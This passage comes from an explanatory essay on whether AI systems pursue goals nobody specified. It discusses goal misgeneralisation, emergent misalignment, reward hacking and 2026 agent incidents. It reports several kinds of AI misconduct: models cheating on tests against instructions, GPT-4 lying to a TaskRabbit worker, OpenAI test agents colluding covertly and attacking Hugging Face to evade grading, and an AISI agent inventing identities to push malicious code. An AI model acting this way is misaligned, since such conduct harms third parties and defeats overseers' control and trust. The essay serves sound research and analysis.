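Totschnig also makes a stronger argument, that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal needs some value to justify it. It would therefore ask whether its own goal was justified, and drop it if it wasn't. He thinks people sometimes do the same when they leave politics to devote themselves to their families. Defenders of the standard argument say that such people never had a single final goal, only a mix of instincts and social influences that prevailed at different times. He accepts that this is sometimes true but doesn't think it explains every case.

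Totschnig's argument, like Pinker's, is weakest where it moves from understanding to caring. An AI could agree that nothing justifies making paperclips and still make them. Most people who learn why evolution gave them a taste for sugar still like it. The argument works only for an agent that already wants its goals to be justified, though Totschnig calls it incontrovertible. Southan and colleagues would call such an agent ends-rational, meaning that it chooses its ends for reasons, and they agree that it might change its goals. But the orthogonality thesis allows for highly intelligent agents that aren't ends-rational.

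Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under our control are unfounded. Even if his argument works, it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, because an AI that gave up paperclips after careful thought could settle on something just as bad for people. Totschnig himself asks what confidence we can have that its new law would include respect for human beings.

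On a university ethics blog, Segerdahl (2022) questions how both sides argue. Totschnig complains that his opponents picture future AI as a more powerful version of today's machines, but he pictures it as a version of human intelligence. Segerdahl suspects that the discussion is mainly about which self-image to project. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions from either side, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to expect from a particular system.

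### Whether present systems fit either argument

The standard argument applies to a system that has a definite final goal, evaluates the future by that goal, and can foresee and prevent changes to it. Present language models may not have a definite final goal. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a forum post about the early language model GPT-3, explains why it is hard to give them one. Before training, the model has no concept of a human being, so nobody can state a goal about humans in its terms. After training, nobody understands the model's connections well enough to insert such a goal. The post predicts, with low confidence, that developers will instead rely on "pressures", like hunger in people, which influence behaviour without fully controlling it. Developers have since become much better at applying such pressures through reinforcement learning, but they still can't write a final goal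 into the weights.

Current models also have little direct control over their goals. Developers change the weights, so a model whose goals change in retraining hasn't revised them itself. A model can still affect training indirectly if it has information about the training and changes its answers accordingly, or if a company lets it write training code for its successor.

Totschnig's argument applies only to a system that understands the world and itself and cares whether its goals are justified. He wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of that time, such as self-driving cars, understood only a limited domain. Language models are much closer to what he had in mind, since they can discuss how developers trained them and whether a goal is worth having. It is much less clear whether such discussions have any lasting effect on what the models pursue, and researchers have only begun to measure changes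 in models' goals.

Present language models also pose a problem for defenders of the standard argument, who say that people change their goals because evolution and culture left them with a muddled set, and that engineers can avoid this by programming a machine properly. Nobody programmed a language model's goals in that sense. The model learned from the writing of millions of people, and its developers then rewarded it for several different things. If people's goals change because they are muddled, we have some reason to expect these models' goals to change too, even if no model ever deliberately reconsiders them.

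## Experiments on goals that training produced and nobody specified

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. Every trained system has a purpose, which is whatever training selected it to do. In the paper's sense, it has a goal only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside it. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle but has no goal, because its designer did any searching for a shape that worked.

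By this definition, a network that labels photographs usually has a purpose but no goal, while one that learned to make plans and compare them would have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the standard such a network uses to compare plans a "mesa-objective". It is a learned goal in a strict sense, and may differ from the standard the engineers used to train the network.

In one thought experiment, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. Like the toaster whose sensor responded to dark surfaces, the agent may have learned to aim for something that merely coincides with the target, in this case red things. Testing it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects would show whether it seeks doors or red things.

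### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't do well by memorising a few of them.

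The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

It did collect many coins by accident, because they were in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

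The result is informative because the agent was competent. If it had fallen into the first pit when the coin moved, we would have learned only that it couldn't cope with new levels. It had all the skills it needed to fetch the coin, and its designers had specified the reward correctly, since only the coin earned points. But the agent had learned to use its skills to pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they consider it more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause very bad results.

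Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so moving right is the better description of its goal.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. So the part that acts had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the agent may not have had a single goal.

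Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in three other games:

| Game | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a shape | The reward is a yellow line | The agent can go to a red line or a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
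| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earns points | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the game with keys, the agent came to pursue keys, which had been only a means to the reward, as an end in themselves, even when they were no longer useful. The yellow gem is a less clear case. The designers rewarded an object that was both yellow and a line, so an agent that prefers yellow is wrong only if they intended it to seek lines.

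Misgeneralisation was fairly easy to prevent in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level. The maze was harder to fix, because the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Both remedies require the designers to know which two things to separate. In CoinRun, they can see the coin and the wall on the screen, but the developers of a coding agent may not think of every case in which the score doesn't reflect whether the code is correct.

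These experiments don't show that the agents had goals in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, a rule such as "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" could produce the same behaviour in CoinRun without any search through plans. The agent has a simple goal that nobody specified if we judge goals by behaviour, but if a goal requires an internal search, the agent may have only a purpose and some habits that stopped serving that purpose.

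### Ranking five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined the stated preferences of 23 language models of very different sizes. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

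They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because models don't always give the same answer, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a bicycle has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer looks for the averages and variances that best fit the choices. If a model's answers contradict one another, no set of numbers will fit them well.

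The fit improved as models got larger, and contradictions became rarer. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers the parrot to the bicycle, the bicycle to a painting, and the painting to the parrot. Random answers to the three questions would produce a cycle like this 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

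Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the researchers note that it may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. Larger models also tended to rank big changes to their own future preferences lower than smaller models did. This bears on whether a model would accept a revised goal, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

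Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that framing can affect a model's judgments, so they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This solves only part of the problem. Suppose a model always chooses the parrot when it is listed first, but only 40% of the time when it is listed second. The combined figure of 70% suggests a moderate preference for parrots, even though the order changed the answer 60% of the time. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between the options in every pair.

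Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same question, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole trend. But a description can be biased in ways that swapping the order won't reveal. For example, "You receive a pet parrot" might rank higher than "You become responsible for a parrot for forty years". A good test would be to rewrite all 500 descriptions without changing the facts and see whether the ranking stayed the same.

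A model can also rank outcomes consistently without pursuing the ones it ranks highest, just as a person can sincerely rank world peace above everything else and never do anything about it. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to another kind of question, but the questions were hypothetical and the models only had to name an option. The CoinRun agent is almost the opposite case, since it couldn't state any preferences but reliably headed in one direction.

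### From insecure code to dangerous advice

Researchers can also give a finished model a little extra training, called fine-tuning, and see what else changes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for help and received code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention.

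As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines and that someone fed up with their husband hire a killer. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

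The researchers trained other models for comparison:

- One learned from secure code in an otherwise similar way.
- Another learned to comply with harmful requests.
- A third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for security holes, for instance to use in teaching.

None of these models developed similar problems. The third comparison is especially useful because that model learned to write the same faulty code, but from examples where the faults helped the user instead of betraying the user's trust, as they did in the original examples. Betley and colleagues think the broad change came from what the original examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

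The effect also appeared without insecure code, in a model trained on number sequences that another model had written after being told to be evil. The sequences included many numbers like 666. A base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant, showed the effect too, so the later stages of training can't be the only cause.

Nobody specified the model's new behaviour, but it is hard to say what goal it serves. Persuading a bored user to take old medicine, for example, wouldn't help AI rule the world. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". It also depends on context, and became more common when they asked the model to answer in a code-like format. The experiment is good evidence that training can spread a tendency far beyond the task, but weaker evidence that the model learned a goal, because a goal should make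 a system's actions work towards the same end.

### Learning to cheat on tests

A coding agent that aims only to pass tests has been a hypothetical example so far, but researchers have trained models that come close. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also showed misaligned behavior in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check how general this was because they didn't have Claude's weights or the full details of its training.

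In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download. They gave four models difficult programming problems, rewarded them mainly for passing tests, and deliberately left three ways to cheat.

In one version, the researchers described the cheats in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In another version, the instructions didn't mention cheating, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts that described the cheats. Two of the four then learned to use them.

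In the first version, the models' instructions forbade cheating but the training rewarded it, and the models ended up cheating. They scored well on a measure that failed to capture what the researchers had asked for, which is called reward hacking. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent scored poorly in the test on the same measure it had been trained on.

We still can't tell from this whether the models had learned a goal of passing tests or just three tricks. To find out, researchers could close those three loopholes and see whether the models looked for a fourth. The models' written reasoning may not help much, because in some runs a model worked through an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated without mentioning that it was cheating.

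Wider misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. Among the models that learned to cheat from the invented documents, with no description of the cheats in their instructions, the highest overall score was 12.8%, for one run of Olmo 7B, a small model. That run gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on one of the six tests, Frame Colleague. The published overall scores fit a plain average of the six, so the other five must have averaged only about 2.4%. A second run of the same model, which differed only in its random starting conditions, scored 39% on Frame Colleague.

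Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. Some of the comparison models also became slightly more misaligned, so not all of the change came from cheating. For two of the four models, training on the invented documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic hadn't found. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model became less misaligned.

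Research outside Anthropic supports the claim that models can learn to cheat against explicit instructions. It only partly supports the claim that cheating then spreads into general misbehaviour, and nobody can yet predict when it will. The replication used smaller models and a different training process, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

### Looking for goals inside the network

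Mazeika and colleagues made an early attempt to find a goal inside a network, rather than infer it only from behaviour. When a model reads a description of an outcome, its internal units take on values called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these activations, to predict the utility they had worked out from the model's choices. In larger models, the probe did nearly as well as the method based on choices.

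This means that the model contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses this information to decide what to do. A similar probe could predict the length of a word from the model's activations, but that wouldn't show that the model had a goal of producing long words. To show that the model uses the ranking, researchers would need to change the activations that encode it and see whether the model's choices changed as predicted.

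*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews more recent research on how narrow fine-tuning changes a model internally. This research shows that such training leaves readable traces in the model's activations, and that a very small change to the weights, called a rank-1 adapter, can make a model broadly misaligned. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary training can adjust all 16 million numbers separately, while a rank-1 adapter builds its whole adjustment from one column and one row of 4,000 numbers each. A network could hardly learn a new and complicated plan from so few numbers, so it seems more likely that the adapter strengthens something the network already contained.

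Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs of this. They recorded a model's activations for a set of questions before the narrow fine-tuning and could use them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in fairly similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated questions. The misalignment was broad, but it affected some questions much more than others.

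These studies bring researchers closer to seeing what fine-tuning changes. They have found a ranking and a general shift in character, but neither is a goal that the network uses in planning.

### The model as an actor

Many researchers think such results have a simpler explanation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot plays a character. A language model learns to continue text, and its training text is full of people and fictional characters who want things. If the conversation so far suggests a rejected lover or a rogue computer, the model will continue in that role. On this view, the model has no goals of its own, even when the character it plays appears to have them.

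Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot playing a character differs from an ordinary actor, who knows in advance which part he will play. A person who thinks of an object keeps the same one in mind throughout the game, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. Its answers are consistent with its earlier ones, yet if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is similarly unsettled and takes shape as the conversation goes on.

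This explains Betley and colleagues' results surprisingly well. Suppose a model starts with a 99% chance of playing a careful assistant and a 1% chance of playing a saboteur, and a saboteur is 18 times as likely to hand over unsafe code without warning the user. One example of such code changes the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, which makes the saboteur about 15% likely. A second example raises that to 77%, and a third to 98%. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the examples push in the same direction. If the user *asked* for unsafe code, both characters would be equally willing to write it, so the odds would stay at 1:99, which matches the harmless result of the teaching version.

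Role-play can explain Mazeika and colleagues' results too. A larger model can play a more consistent character, so its answers will contradict each other less often. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text.

The twenty questions example also suggests testing for a settled goal by restarting a system from the same point many times. If it has such a goal, it should pursue the same end each time. The CoinRun agent went through the wall on all 114 occasions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave a malicious answer about one time in five and otherwise behaved acceptably, which looks more like occasionally switching roles than pursuing a settled goal.

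### The TaskRabbit story

Another version of this argument is that the experimenters supplied the goal. The best-known example is GPT-4, which reportedly hired a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told this story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

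In 2026 the magazine Nautilus compared the story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service, and told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and the false name Mary Brown, and used the website on its behalf. When the model lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's published description left out the prompts and this help.

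So the story is no evidence that GPT-4 had a learned goal of getting past captchas or deceiving anyone. The researchers gave it its final goal and most of the plan. The lie may still have been GPT-4's own, since the instructions Nautilus quotes don't mention a vision impairment. Nautilus points out that a person would be likely to say this in that situation, and that the internet contains many accounts of blind people struggling with captchas. That explains where the excuse came from, but the excuse also helped with the task by keeping the worker on the job. At most, GPT-4 chose a dishonest subgoal to reach a goal that someone had given it.

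### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), also at the UK AI Security Institute, think stories like this have had far too much influence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

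They see similar weaknesses in AI research:

- It relies on striking anecdotes without saying how often the behaviour happens.
- Many experiments have no proper comparison, so they can't rule out a dull explanation, such as that the model was following instructions.
- There is no agreed theory of what would count as evidence.
- Researchers use words like "pretend" and "willing", which assume that the model has beliefs and desires.

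They also object to frightening cover stories. A model that receives two conflicting instructions may waver between them, and if one is to shut down, a researcher can report that the model tries to avoid shutdown. They suggest the same experiment could be about desserts. If the model wavers just as much over which of two puddings to recommend, its apparent fear of being switched off is probably just confusion about which instruction to follow.

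Their criticism mostly concerns other experiments, and the better studies of learned goals meet much of it. Betley and colleagues counted how often the behaviour occurred, trained several comparison models, and published their paper in *Nature* after peer review. Golechha and colleagues used a comparison with no opportunity to cheat, and reported results that didn't fit. Langosco and colleagues considered two explanations of their agent's behaviour and built a level to decide between them. The objection to mentalistic language is harder to meet, but the CoinRun result can be described without it. Saying that the agent keeps moving right in levels where the coin is elsewhere predicts its behaviour as well as saying that it has a goal.

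Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can have misaligned goals. They accept that agents already form interim goals without instruction, as when a coding agent decides to download a software library. They also accept that OpenAI's model o3 cheated at chess. Against a much stronger program, it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games. But they criticise the researchers who ran the experiment for also counting unexpected moves as hacks, since a strange move may just be a bad one.

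### Where role-play runs out

The CoinRun agent learned from the pixels on the screen and its score, not from text, so it had no character to imitate, and nobody asked it to run to the end of the level. Role-play therefore can't be the only way a system comes to pursue something its designers didn't intend. The agent is tiny compared with a language model, but language models also go through reinforcement learning, and there is no obvious reason why training them on text first would remove the problem.

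The cheating models are also difficult to explain by role-play alone. Their instructions asked for an honest assistant, so a model that only played the part in its prompt would have been honest. These models cheated because rewards had changed their weights. Role-play could still be part of the explanation if reinforcement learning made another character more likely, such as a programmer who cheats. But that character would come from training and persist when the prompt asks for a different one, which makes it harder to distinguish from a learned goal.

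*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a stranger result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. In the earlier number experiment, a reader could have guessed that an unpleasant character had written the sequences, but these filtered ones contained no obvious clue. They may still carry some statistical trace of the character, but if so, the model isn't learning the part as a person would, by recognising what sort of character would write them.

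Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models in 2023, and said it was unclear how later fine-tuning would affect their role-play account. They thought the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down with fine-tuning. Since then developers have used far more reinforcement learning, much of it to train agents to finish long tasks, so an account of base models may fit those agents less well.

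Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. Nobody can tell from the performance what the actor wants or what he will do after the show. This is a good reason not to treat one staged scenario as proof of a model's real desires. But an actor has preferences of his own that usually keep him from shooting anyone offstage, and nobody has shown that a language model has anything like them. Even if a chatbot is only role-playing an instinct for survival, Shanahan and colleagues think it could do at least as much harm as a real person under serious threat.

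## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what the agents were pursuing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, an agent in a British government test invented several people and used them to press a programmer to accept malicious code. Critics of the laboratory experiments complain that researchers set up the behavior they then find remarkable. These incidents avoid that problem because nobody planned them, but they also lack a comparison group.

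### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, it had to use the intended weakness and would fail if it got the flag another way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It also switched off some of its products' usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

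Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any model in its internal tests. Some agents with such tasks found an unintended way to leave one another messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

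METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were pursuing. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

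The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues about how the scoring worked. They already had the answers, since they had worked out within hours of the first messages how to produce the flag for any task. But they worried about a second check, in which they believed a program would read the record of each agent's work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Most people first assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported this in July, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that she had expected it too.

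About 700 agents attacked a company largely to get around a second check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. This is a good example of why McCarthy and Dennett defended attributing beliefs and goals to machines. The actual scoring doesn't explain the attack, but the attack makes sense if we assume that the agents were trying to pass and had a false belief about how to do it.

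### How METR inferred a motive

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and METR had about 1,300 of these records. Many ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. For the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits, GPT-5.6 Sol noted every motive it detected:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
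|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top two motives, so the counts alone can't show which mattered more. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol choose a main motive for each agent. The model chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

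METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. It also thinks the two leading motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how they were scored. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the reading, was one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR didn't notice it lying but can't rule out that it misled them. What an agent writes, like a chatbot's "thinking" text, also may not reflect its actual motives.

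Evidence besides the labels also supports the conclusion. METR estimates that most of the activity on the message board in the day and a half before the attack went into ways to deceive the scoring, such as altering the record of an agent's work. Agents that only wanted the flag would have had no reason to do this. One of the main organisers also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the agents it had sent there found no link to the test, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

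OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference is small for most purposes, because in both accounts the agents were trying to pass. METR's account is better supported, and it implies a longer chain of subgoals than looking up solutions would, because the agents already had the answers and set out to learn how they would be graded.

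### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in what must have been 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. The 21% figure may be misleading, because a single agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

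That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI says it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". But it also says the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and that deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

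AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, which matters a good deal for judging the deception. Its task took place on a simulated network, and if it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it was playing a game in which tricking opponents may be allowed. Deceiving the maintainer would still be dangerous, but it would be weaker evidence about whether the agent would deceive someone it knew to be real.

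### Rogue or obedient?

Many news reports said the agents had "gone rogue", and several writers objected. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai argues that only humans go rogue. His title refers to a 1983 film in which a computer plays a war game that threatens to start a real nuclear war. He writes that if people don't specify limits on what software may do, they shouldn't be surprised when it tries every option to reach its goal.

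Others object mainly that the word hides human responsibility. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it gives human traits to something nonhuman. A later Fortune article says such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think the agents acted by themselves may not ask who was responsible. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks it has shielded OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny. Kaplan's view that this was a badly run test is consistent with these objections.

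OpenAI's own account supports the view that the company bears responsibility. It set tasks that couldn't be solved and removed safeguards. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an earlier group of agents already using a similar message board, and the staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* suggests "off leash" as a better description than "rogue", which seems fair as an account of the company's part.

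Desai's explanation fits the agents less well, because OpenAI *had* specified a limit. The agents discussed it at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". An obedient agent given an impossible task would have reported that it was impossible. METR searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating and hacking, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

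The test was badly run, which explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why they responded to an impossible task by attacking another company. The agents were capable of restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be manipulating a real person. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

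Any obedience the agents showed was partly to each other. For a quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample, one motive was an assignment from another agent, and METR thinks the agents may have taken such messages as instructions.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doesn't think the agents were malicious either, but he finds this worrying. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), he compares them to the sorcerer's apprentice's broom, which kept fetching water until it flooded the house. An agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. A filter for bad instructions wouldn't help, because the instructions were fine. When the British report came out, he called such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

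The genie is a good comparison for the British case, where the agent was trying to do its task and had no instruction against deceiving people. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because a genie does what it is asked, while OpenAI's agents behaved more like someone who can't do a task and tampers with the measure of whether it was done.

People can see the incident as a warning without using the word "rogue". Cotra called it "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called it the clearest warning shot so far. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. It adds that the guardrails in its products would have caught the behaviour. That may be true, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in customers believing it.

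Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, who said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He is right if an agenda means a final goal unrelated to the task. But without being told to, the agents chose to study the scoring program, recruit one another and create false identities, and these subgoals caused the harm.

In the table of motives, two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in shared infrastructure or login details, which would be useful whatever their task. Bostrom and Omohundro's theory of instrumental convergence would have predicted this, but the result supports the theory only modestly, because all the agents were taking the same test and nearly all ran on the same model.

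### Did the agents have a learned goal of scoring well?

One way to test whether an agent has learned a goal of passing is to block its usual cheat and see whether it finds another. OpenAI came close to running this test by accident. The tasks were impossible to pass honestly, and a false belief about a second check kept the agents from using the obvious cheat. They then tried to get the same result in several quite different ways, by replacing the program they were supposed to attack with an easier one, altering records and interfering with the grading itself. A model that had only memorised a few tricks would probably have run out of them.

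OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests that such a goal could have come from what the training rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident, as did probing off-limits parts of the system. The training rewarded both behaviors, although nobody had asked for them.

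Still, the goal of passing may have come from the prompt, which told the agents what would make them fail. OpenAI also reports that the tendency to break into other systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that the company uses in its products. Such a drop could mean that the model takes its purpose from its surroundings, or that it always pursues a high score and has learned that cheating won't help under those conditions. To test which explanation is right, researchers could keep the product instructions and convince the model that nothing would detect or punish cheating.

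METR's records can't settle the matter. METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and its remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. It sampled only agents that had already found an unsanctioned message board, so the sample can't show how common the behaviour was among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched.

The agents may also have learned a goal of helping each other, which has received less attention. They helped each other a great deal, usually with no clear benefit to their own tasks. They rarely traded favours, and METR didn't notice any agents leaving the shared work to others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool when they had one. It believes that this habit spread to improvised channels and that training then reinforced it. Nobody intended agents with separate tasks to help each other cheat, and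 a goal of scoring well doesn't explain why an agent would spend time on another agent's score. However, a habit of answering requests might explain this behaviour without any goal of helping.

### Survival, new goals and feelings

Some agents went further and gave up their own runs. To find out how the scoring worked, a few had to try experiments that could crash the system they ran on or make the agents themselves fail. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed.

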